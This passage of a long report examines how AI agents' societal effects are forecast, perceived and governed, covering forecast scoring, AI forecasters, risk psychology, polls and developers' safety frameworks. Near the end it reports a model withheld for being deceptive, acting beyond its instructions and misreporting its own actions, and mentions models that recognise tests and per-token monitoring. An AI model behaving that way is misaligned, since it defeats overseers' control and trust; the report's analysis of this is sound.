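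Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects agents to be good enough for 10% of firms by 2028 and expects half of those firms to adopt them, so she forecasts that 5% of firms will use agents. If agents turn out to be good enough for 50% of firms but only a tenth of those adopt them, the total is still 5%. She gets a perfect score even though both estimates were off by a factor of five, and her next forecast may be terrible. To find out what she knows, researchers would have to ask about capability and adoption separately, with the adoption question assuming a stated level of capability.

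### Rare events

Checking forecasts of disasters is much harder, because disasters are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a fault in AI agents will cause a serious payments failure in a given country in a given year, and the true rate is 5%. Each year with a failure multiplies the odds that the rate is 5% rather than 1% by five. Each year without one slightly favours her forecast, because it multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96.

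Statisticians add up evidence by taking logarithms. The average gain per case is 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99), which is about 0.041. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.041 gives about 73 cases.

The figure of 73 cases is only an average. Four failures in 73 cases would make the odds 36 to 1 against the forecaster, but three would make them only 7 to 1, and if the true rate is 5%, three or fewer failures will occur about half the time. If the true rate is 1%, showing that she was right would take even more cases, about 121 on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 1% over 5%.

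The cases must also be comparable and independent. If banks in 73 countries all run the same agent, those countries don't provide 73 independent cases, because one fault could hit them all. Correlated failure makes disasters worse and forecasts of them harder to check. A forecast of an event that kills a tenth of humanity can't be checked across separate cases, because there is only one world to observe.

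Tetlock and colleagues give an example of how fragile a forecasting record can be when the event in question has not happened yet. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. No weapon was used, and the specialists' average Brier score over 10 and 25 years was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73.

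They recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions. When a disaster happens, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 1% from one who said 0.1% (0.980 against 0.998). The logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 4.6 for the first and 6.9 for the second. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round small risks down to zero, but it doesn't supply the missing cases.

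Another approach is to look for earlier signs. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Few events before 2030, short of a disaster, could be that informative.

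### AI forecasters

If AI systems could forecast as well as the best people, researchers could ask them far more questions than any human panel would answer. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI and human forecasts using ForecastBench, which regularly poses new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have memorised the answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *ForecastBench* and found that expert forecasters beat the best language model on a set of 200 questions.

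Half of the score comes from "dataset" questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute generates automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

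In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent news, and it ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, and the institute described parity only as "likely".

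Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even that. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw. They also had little chance to update their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although a randomised trial had found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment considers many of the market questions too easy to answer from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute concedes the main point, that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

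Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. An analysis titled *The copier line* found that 437 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored significantly worse than the market price, so most would have done better by copying it exactly. This is consistent with the finding of parity, since superforecasters may not have beaten the price either. But a high score on market questions can depend heavily on the traders' judgment.

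Outside ForecastBench, people still seem to be more accurate than AI systems. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the AI's had dipped below 90%. For that one decision, forecasting 100% instead of 92% changes the Brier score by less than 0.01, so Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters consistently beat the market matters more than its example. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters were more accurate than AI systems, which were nearly as accurate as the users' combined forecast.

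These contests mostly reward accuracy over weeks or months. Nobody has tested AI forecasters over 24 years, so a model's success at predicting next month's share prices is a poor reason to trust the leading models' estimate of a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* asks whether AI forecasters will soon become far more accurate than people or level off because world events are only so predictable. If their accuracy levels off, running more of them will make forecasts cheaper but won't make distant social effects much easier to foresee.

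## How people perceive these risks

Society's response is the last step between what AI agents can do and the consequences that follow, and people respond to what they fear or welcome as well as to what is likely. A forecast that voters will demand limits on agents, or will ignore agents, is a prediction about psychology. The errors that psychologists have found in ordinary judgments of risk may also affect forecasters' own judgments.

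### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used people's behaviour to estimate how much risk they accept. He concluded that, for the same benefit, they tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards others impose on them, such as food preservatives. His method assumed that society had already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit.

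*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a 1978 study in which psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked participants to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included how new the risk was, how much control people had over it, whether they took it voluntarily and whether they dreaded it. Participants also judged how risky each activity was and how strictly it should be regulated.

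Many of the ratings are correlated. For example, hazards that people consider voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method that combines overlapping scales into a few, reduces most of the list to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that a hazard's position on these factors, especially dread, predicts quite well how risky laypeople think it is and how much regulation they want. Experts' risk ratings depend much more on expected deaths per year. Laypeople can also estimate deaths, and their estimates somewhat resemble the technical ones, but laypeople use the word "risk" to mean more than deaths.

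People sometimes react to an accident more strongly than the number of victims would predict. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that an accident with a poorly understood technology alarms people because they take it as a sign of future trouble. By the same reasoning, the Hugging Face attack could lead to more changes in the rules for agents than a much costlier invoicing error whose cause everyone understands.

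The two factors have held up fairly well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found both again, but for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. This third factor matters for AI because many people worry mainly about control.

### Where AI agents fall

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as a typical example of a highly novel risk that people feel they have little control over. Researchers can check such descriptions against large sets of ratings, such as those for 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. But a rating of "artificial intelligence" combines people's feelings about chatbots, agents and robots in films.

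Agents are less familiar than chatbots, even to people who know AI well. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) surveyed 64 students, most of them in computer science. Almost all were at least moderately familiar with tools such as ChatGPT, but 25% had never used an agent and another 11% weren't sure whether they had. Unfamiliarity seems to increase fear. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, found that those less familiar with generative AI were more afraid of its influence over knowledge.

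Fear might therefore fade as people get used to agents, but *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid for the future. Gallup, which ran the survey, calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". This pattern doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, since rich countries also differ in other ways, such as having more office jobs to lose.

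How much people dread agents probably depends on which agent they imagine. Far more people would dread one that could shut down a power grid than one that pays invoices. Dread of the more dangerous agents may also spread to the others. Slovic and colleagues mention a suggestion that people feared nuclear reactors partly because of their similarity to nuclear weapons.

Choice also affects how people perceive risk. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults about agents in homes and hospitals, such as one that sends an alert when an elderly parent falls. Participants were far more likely to be glad that others could use such agents than to want one themselves, even though the researchers told them to assume the agents performed at least as well as an average person. Some may have had no need for one, but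 the result fits Starr's finding that people tolerate risks they can decline. Mass deployment makes agents harder to decline, since a small supplier, for example, can't opt out of the invoice agents its customers use.

### Shortcuts that distort judgment

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this shortcut, called availability, in 1973. They read participants lists of 39 names, such as 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When they asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

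People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, which is called the availability heuristic. This can inflate fear, because one attack by hundreds of agents is easier to remember than thousands of uneventful evaluations. It can also make people complacent about failures that haven't happened yet. For example, there has never been a day when every payment agent failed, so a bank manager may conclude that it won't happen.

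The affect heuristic is a tendency to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general feeling about it. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues told participants about only one of the two, for example that nuclear power had large benefits. Participants then tended to judge its risks to be lower, although they had been told nothing about the risks. A programmer who loves her coding agent may therefore underestimate the chance that it leaks data, while a bookkeeper who lost his job to an agent may overestimate it. However, one study that Slovic and colleagues cite identified a group of people who considered some activities both risky and highly beneficial.

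People also tend to neglect scale. In a 1992 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Other surveys have found more sensitivity to scale. When people do neglect it, a payments failure at 100 firms may alarm them about as much as one at a million firms, so they will worry too much about the small failure or too little about the large one.

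Added detail can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with an invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. A detailed scenario like Citrini's can seem convincing for the same reason.

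People tend to judge an event more likely when it is split into alternatives joined by "or". This is the unpacking effect, and it differs from the conjunction effect, which comes from joining events with "and". In a 1994 experiment by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated that 58% of deaths have natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The true share was above 90%, so the added detail made the estimates more accurate. Listing ten ways that AI agents could cause a disaster will probably also raise people's estimates, but whether that corrects or exaggerates the risk depends on whether their estimates were too low to begin with.

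An incomplete list can cause the opposite mistake. In another 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With the full diagram, people attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed three branches, that category should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. If a bank's risk checklist for agents omits shared models, its staff may feel much safer than they should because they will give too little weight to "other".

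### What the polls asked

Polls also measure feelings about AI, and the answers depend on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys. The table includes two of them, along with results from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. The last column gives positive answers as a share of all positive and negative answers.

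| Question to US adults | Negative | Positive | Positive share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More concerned or more excited about AI (Pew, June 2026)** | 52% | 9% | 15% |
| **AI's current impact on society (Ipsos)** | 35% | 10% | 22% |
| **Impact on society over 20 years (Pew, February 2026)** | 40% | 16% | 29% |
| **Impact on the country over ten years (Annenberg, early 2026)** | 42% | 17% | 29% |
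| **More harm or more good (Quinnipiac, March 2026)** | 55% | 34% | 38% |
| **Impact on you personally over 20 years (Pew, February 2026)** | 31% | 23% | 43% |

The negative answers outnumber the positive ones in every row, but the ratio varies from almost six to one to about four to three. Some of this variation comes from the middle option. In Pew's June survey, 37% chose a middle answer, and if most of them were mild optimists, removing that option would greatly increase the positive share. Pew's two February questions differ only in whom AI affects, and people were more hopeful about themselves than about society. Depending on the question it cited, a newspaper could truthfully report that Americans are overwhelmingly worried about AI or that they are fairly evenly divided about how it will affect them personally.

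Question wording can also distort trends. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But Roser notes that the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples, which may have made AI sound less threatening.

In September 2026 the pollster Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk, which is reasonable if "a risk" means any chance above zero. But Quinnipiac did not ask for a probability, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly be very concerned.

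Later that month, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

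People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Support could well have been lower if the question had also mentioned possible downsides of a pause, such as delayed medicines.

How pollsters recruit respondents can matter even more than how they word their questions. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random, and cites a poll open to anyone in which one in five young American adults appeared to deny the Holocaust. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

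American opinion is also a poor guide to the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A forecaster who used American polls to predict how the world will react to agents would probably overestimate resistance.

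### Whether framing changes minds

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Their three online experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms or as beneficial, and then rated their concerns.

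Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their worry about discrimination or job losses. Present harms remained the greater concern, and respondents clearly distinguished them from abstract scenarios, according to the University of Zurich. This is good evidence that concern about catastrophe does not crowd out concern about present harms in individual readers. The evidence is weaker for parliaments and newspapers, where time spent on one risk is not available for another.

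Other critics object to language that makes AI sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Each text had one version with human-like language and one without. For example, some people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared answers before and after reading on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. On 12 of them, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, and on the other it was inconclusive.

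A further 97 people read unedited articles about AI's dangers. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). A Bayes factor of 37 means that the results were 37 times as probable if views had changed as if they hadn't. Surprisingly, the evidence that people became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, and their views on AI replacing workers barely changed.

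This part of the experiment compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so any change may partly reflect people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also described AI in more human-like terms after reading the warnings. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is usually considered weak.

A single event can also change the probabilities people give. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to come, so even the 50% is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Effects like these may not last,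 since most of the opinion change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded when they contacted participants again.

### Mistaken about risk, or judging something else

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that US voters considered large-scale AI risks more likely than experts did. One explanation is that the public overestimates these risks, since most people have little experience of agents, learn about them from memorable stories and can change their views after one evening's discussion. Experience seems to improve people's judgment of other hazards. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that laypeople and experts often agree about hurricanes, especially in high-risk areas, but disagree markedly about nuclear waste.

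The other explanation is that people care about things a probability leaves out, such as consent, fairness and control. For example, a city might replace its benefits staff with agents that make half as many mistakes but give no explanations and allow no appeals. A resident who knew the exact error rates could still object. Slovic and colleagues cite critics who held that arguments about risk are often about which institutions should decide and who should bear the hazards. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

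Several findings support this second explanation. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which how likely people thought an AI scenario was had little or no relation to how risky or beneficial they thought it would be. LEAP's public panel thought a major AI disaster was about half as likely as its experts did, even though fewer of the public expected AI to be good for the country. Greater pessimism about AI therefore doesn't always come from higher estimates of disaster. People also differ in what they stand to lose. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that women see more risk partly because they are more exposed to it, though also because they are more averse to risk in general.

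A concern for fairness doesn't make a probability estimate accurate. If someone's distrust of AI companies leads her to say that agents will probably cause a banking collapse next year, evidence about banks can show that she is wrong. But failure rates can't refute the view that nobody should have to deal with an agent without agreeing to it, because that is a moral judgment rather than a forecast.

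Researchers could test why people oppose an agent by telling some opponents how rarely it fails and offering others a right to a human decision. If opposition fell only in the first group, people had probably overestimated the failure rate, whereas a fall only in the second would mean they wanted control. A forecaster predicting an election may not need to know the reason, but a government deciding how to respond does, because publishing safety statistics would do little for people who want a right of appeal.

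### The experts' own blind spots

Expertise does not remove these biases. Professional forecasters judged an invasion and a diplomatic break together more likely than the break alone, and professional car mechanics failed to notice that causes were missing. Experts who equate risk with expected deaths may also fail to foresee a public reaction like the one to Three Mile Island.

Developers tend to concentrate on the risks closest to their own product. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents and asked them to rank risks relevant to their work. They prioritized risks to the agent's performance, customers' willingness to use it and the business. They paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy, and were reluctant to adopt safeguards that delayed the product or seemed to be someone else's job. All of them worked for one company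 and had already dealt with agents' risks, so developers elsewhere may pay even less attention to effects on society.

Developers' priorities make sense for people who have to deliver a working product. But a team that can see its own agent break a rule still can't see what a million agents from different companies do together. If every developer leaves these indirect effects to somebody else, they may go unexamined even when each product is built carefully. Companies also have a financial interest in what any examination finds.

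The affect heuristic may also lead people who build agents and enjoy using them to underestimate the risks, and lead researchers who entered the field because they feared a catastrophe to underestimate the benefits. Researchers who spend their days imagining how AI could go wrong will have many vivid examples in mind as well.

A survey of 272 experts hints that what comes to mind affects specialists' concerns too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. The study suggests that some risks may be more salient to people outside the relevant field. The rankings may also differ because all the experts chose top concerns, but each rated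 severity only for risks they knew well.

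## How developers and regulators assess societal effects

Developers decide which AI models to release and when, so what they overlook affects everyone else. The leading companies explain how they make these decisions in documents usually called safety frameworks. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, although the EU and California have begun to attach legal duties to the frameworks.

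### From a named danger to a release decision

A framework begins with a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks. For each one, the company describes what a model would have to be able to do to make the danger serious. Staff then test new models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, and if those aren't good enough, it withholds the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other promises these frameworks share, including to set timetables for testing and to try not to underestimate what a model can do.

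The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws.

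OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Each danger except manipulation has three tiers. For cyberattacks, a model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and one in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

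A low score on these tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model could carry out a real attack, so OpenAI also consults experts and outside testers. It treats the best performance its staff can get from a model as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since users may find ways to get more. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Several companies did the same in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests for biological weapons risks were inconclusive.

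On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards, some of which are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token a model produces and adds about 20% to the computing cost. That is far less than the doubling that Shavit and colleagues thought possible in 2023, but it is still enough to tempt a company to skip the monitoring if its rivals don't have the same expense.

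### What the thresholds leave out

Suppose the shared fault in the invoice agent makes a million firms overpay by $2,000 each in the same week. The losses total $2 billion, twice OpenAI's figure for severe harm if they count as a single incident. But the failure involves no attack, weapon or manipulation, and every firm can still switch its agent off. It therefore fits none of the four named dangers, so no tier applies to the model that caused it.

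This omission matters because LEAP's panellists most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. OpenAI's framework has detailed tiers for cyberattacks but none for ordinary infrastructure errors, job losses, concentration of power or harmful interactions among agents. Of the four indirect effects that OpenAI staff listed in 2023, only the balance between attack and defence has a clear counterpart among the dangers named in the framework.

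Manipulation comes closest to a diffuse social effect, since OpenAI includes election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion in this category. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and relies more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand. This is reasonable because a persuasive model's effect depends on how many people talk to it and for how long, which nobody can observe in a laboratory. However, evidence of harm may arrive only after a manipulation campaign has begun.

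Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also sets them for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Automated research could concentrate power in whichever company achieved it first, so the thresholds for it relate to an indirect effect, but they measure the model's ability, not how much power the company would gain. Neither company has thresholds for unemployment or for failures that arise when many harmless agents interact.

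Developers have good reasons not to make a release depend on a forecast of unemployment. If one company withheld a bookkeeping agent, most of its customers could buy a similar one elsewhere, and almost as many bookkeepers would lose their jobs. A company that withheld products to protect employment would also be making economic policy without having been elected. But every developer can reason this way, so someone else has to assess the combined effects of their products, which requires knowing what the developers are about to release.

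Frameworks also tend to miss dangers that nobody has identified yet. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't systematically list possible misuses of their systems. One difficulty is that a model's abilities change with the tools and instructions users give it, so people who test the model on its own may never see the combination that causes harm.

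### Research on society

Some companies study the missing subjects separately. The Anthropic Institute combines the company's teams that test the limits of its models, study how people use them and track their economic effects. In the launch announcement, Anthropic also promised work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May. The table compares some of the agenda's questions with the dangers in OpenAI's framework. The two documents have different purposes, so a gap in one company's column doesn't mean that the company ignores the subject.

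| Effect | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic Institute's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Three tiers of capability | Does AI favour attackers, and can defenders keep up? |
| **Public opinion** | Exploratory approach, mainly monitoring | How do beliefs change when many people consult the same few models? |
| **Jobs** | Not a named danger | How will employment change, and how will juniors gain experience? |
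| **Concentration of power** | Not a named danger | Will AI use concentrate in a few firms, and will it make surveillance cheaper? |
| **Agents interacting** | Not a named danger | What norms emerge between agents, and how do they influence one another? |

The agenda covers far more of the steps between AI capabilities and their societal consequences than a framework does, including who adopts AI, how firms reorganise and whether insurers and regulators can respond quickly enough. It doesn't directly address a fault that stops many firms' agents at once, though Anthropic has separately studied how models' behavioural tendencies can cause unexpected failures in groups of agents.

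No stated policy allows any of this research to delay a release. Anthropic says the Institute will "shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and provide evidence to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. But the agenda doesn't specify any finding that would require anyone to act. If the Institute's economists predicted that the next model would put a million people out of work, Anthropic could publish the prediction and release the model without delay. By contrast, if testing puts a model above OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI has committed not to release it without adequate safeguards.

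Anthropic's agenda includes the open research question of whether AI companies and governments could together control how fast AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to influence inflation. If so, a developer could eventually release a model to hospitals immediately and to payment processors more slowly, which would be more useful than having to choose between full release and none. Anthropic also asks whether the public would benefit from such control.

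### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic cites Glasswing as an example of how its analyses of cyber threats affect how it releases technology.

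Tests provided the evidence about Mythos, but deciding whether a limited release was the right response also required judgments about how fast organisations would repair their software and how soon attackers would get a comparable model. These aren't properties of Mythos, so testing it couldn't settle them. Suppose Mythos could find 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers could repair 60 a week. If attackers caught up after 10 weeks, 400 flaws would remain, but if they caught up after 20 weeks, none would.

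The reasoning therefore included a forecast about society, at least implicitly. The forecast covered only one kind of harm over a short period, and outsiders can't score it unless someone states how much time the limited release would gain. Researchers who met in Singapore in May to set priorities for AI safety reported a broad expectation that similar abilities would spread, partly through open models, and disrupt cybersecurity within months. The wave of attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November did involve cheap open models, but the attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and a head start in finding unknown flaws does little to fix those.

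### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra relied more directly on tests. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions.

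These reasons all concern the model's behaviour. Jain's reported explanation didn't mention jobs, markets or how many agents would run on the model. Such tests still help predict what a model would do at scale. If the old model exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000 and the new one in two, then over 100 million daily tasks the new model exceeds its authority 10,000 more times.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can miss a growing problem. Suppose the next model exceeds its authority at the same rate per task as the old one, but customers use it for 500 million tasks a day. It would exceed its authority 50,000 times a day, more than the rejected model would have at the old volume, yet it would pass the comparison. To notice the increase, OpenAI would need a forecast of use and a limit on total harm as well as a failure rate.

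The case does show that a framework can lead a company to give up a product. The evidence that had this effect was a failed test, which showed OpenAI's leadership a specific defect in GPT-6.1 Astra. Forecast effects on society would have been harder to attribute to that model and easier to dispute.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Companies that sign must trace how a model could lead to harm (risk modelling) and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be (risk estimation).

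However, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is. One company could call a risk "moderate" while another gave it a 2% probability with a wide range, and a regulator would have no common scale for comparing the two assessments.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. It leaves the details of how to assess and manage risks largely to the companies. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that what counts as a violation is unclear. OpenAI's revenue in late 2025 was $20 billion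 a year, a rate at which it takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Because companies can be fined for breaking commitments they write themselves, they also have a reason to commit to less.

Leaving the method open is useful while the science is changing. If legislators had written the best tests of 2023 into law, companies might still be running them on models that can recognise when they are in a test. But an open method makes the duty hard to enforce, because a company can satisfy it with almost any analysis that looks serious. Even a good estimate doesn't settle whether to release a model unless the company has stated how much risk it will accept. Two companies might disagree about whether an annual 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion-dollar attack is tolerable.

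### Two ways to model the risk

Jackson and colleagues based their September 2026 paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Other industries have modelled rare disasters for decades. Engineers in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This method works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail. A language model has too many uses for such a list to be complete, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

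The paper compares two proposals for AI. One starts from scenarios, traces the steps from hazard to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each path is. The other sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

Such a network can allow for weaknesses that the invoice agent shares with the agent that checks its work. Suppose each fails in 1% of weeks. If the failures are independent, both happen in the same week about once in 10,000 weeks. If the checker fails in half the weeks when the invoice agent fails, both fail about once in 200 weeks, which is fifty times as often.

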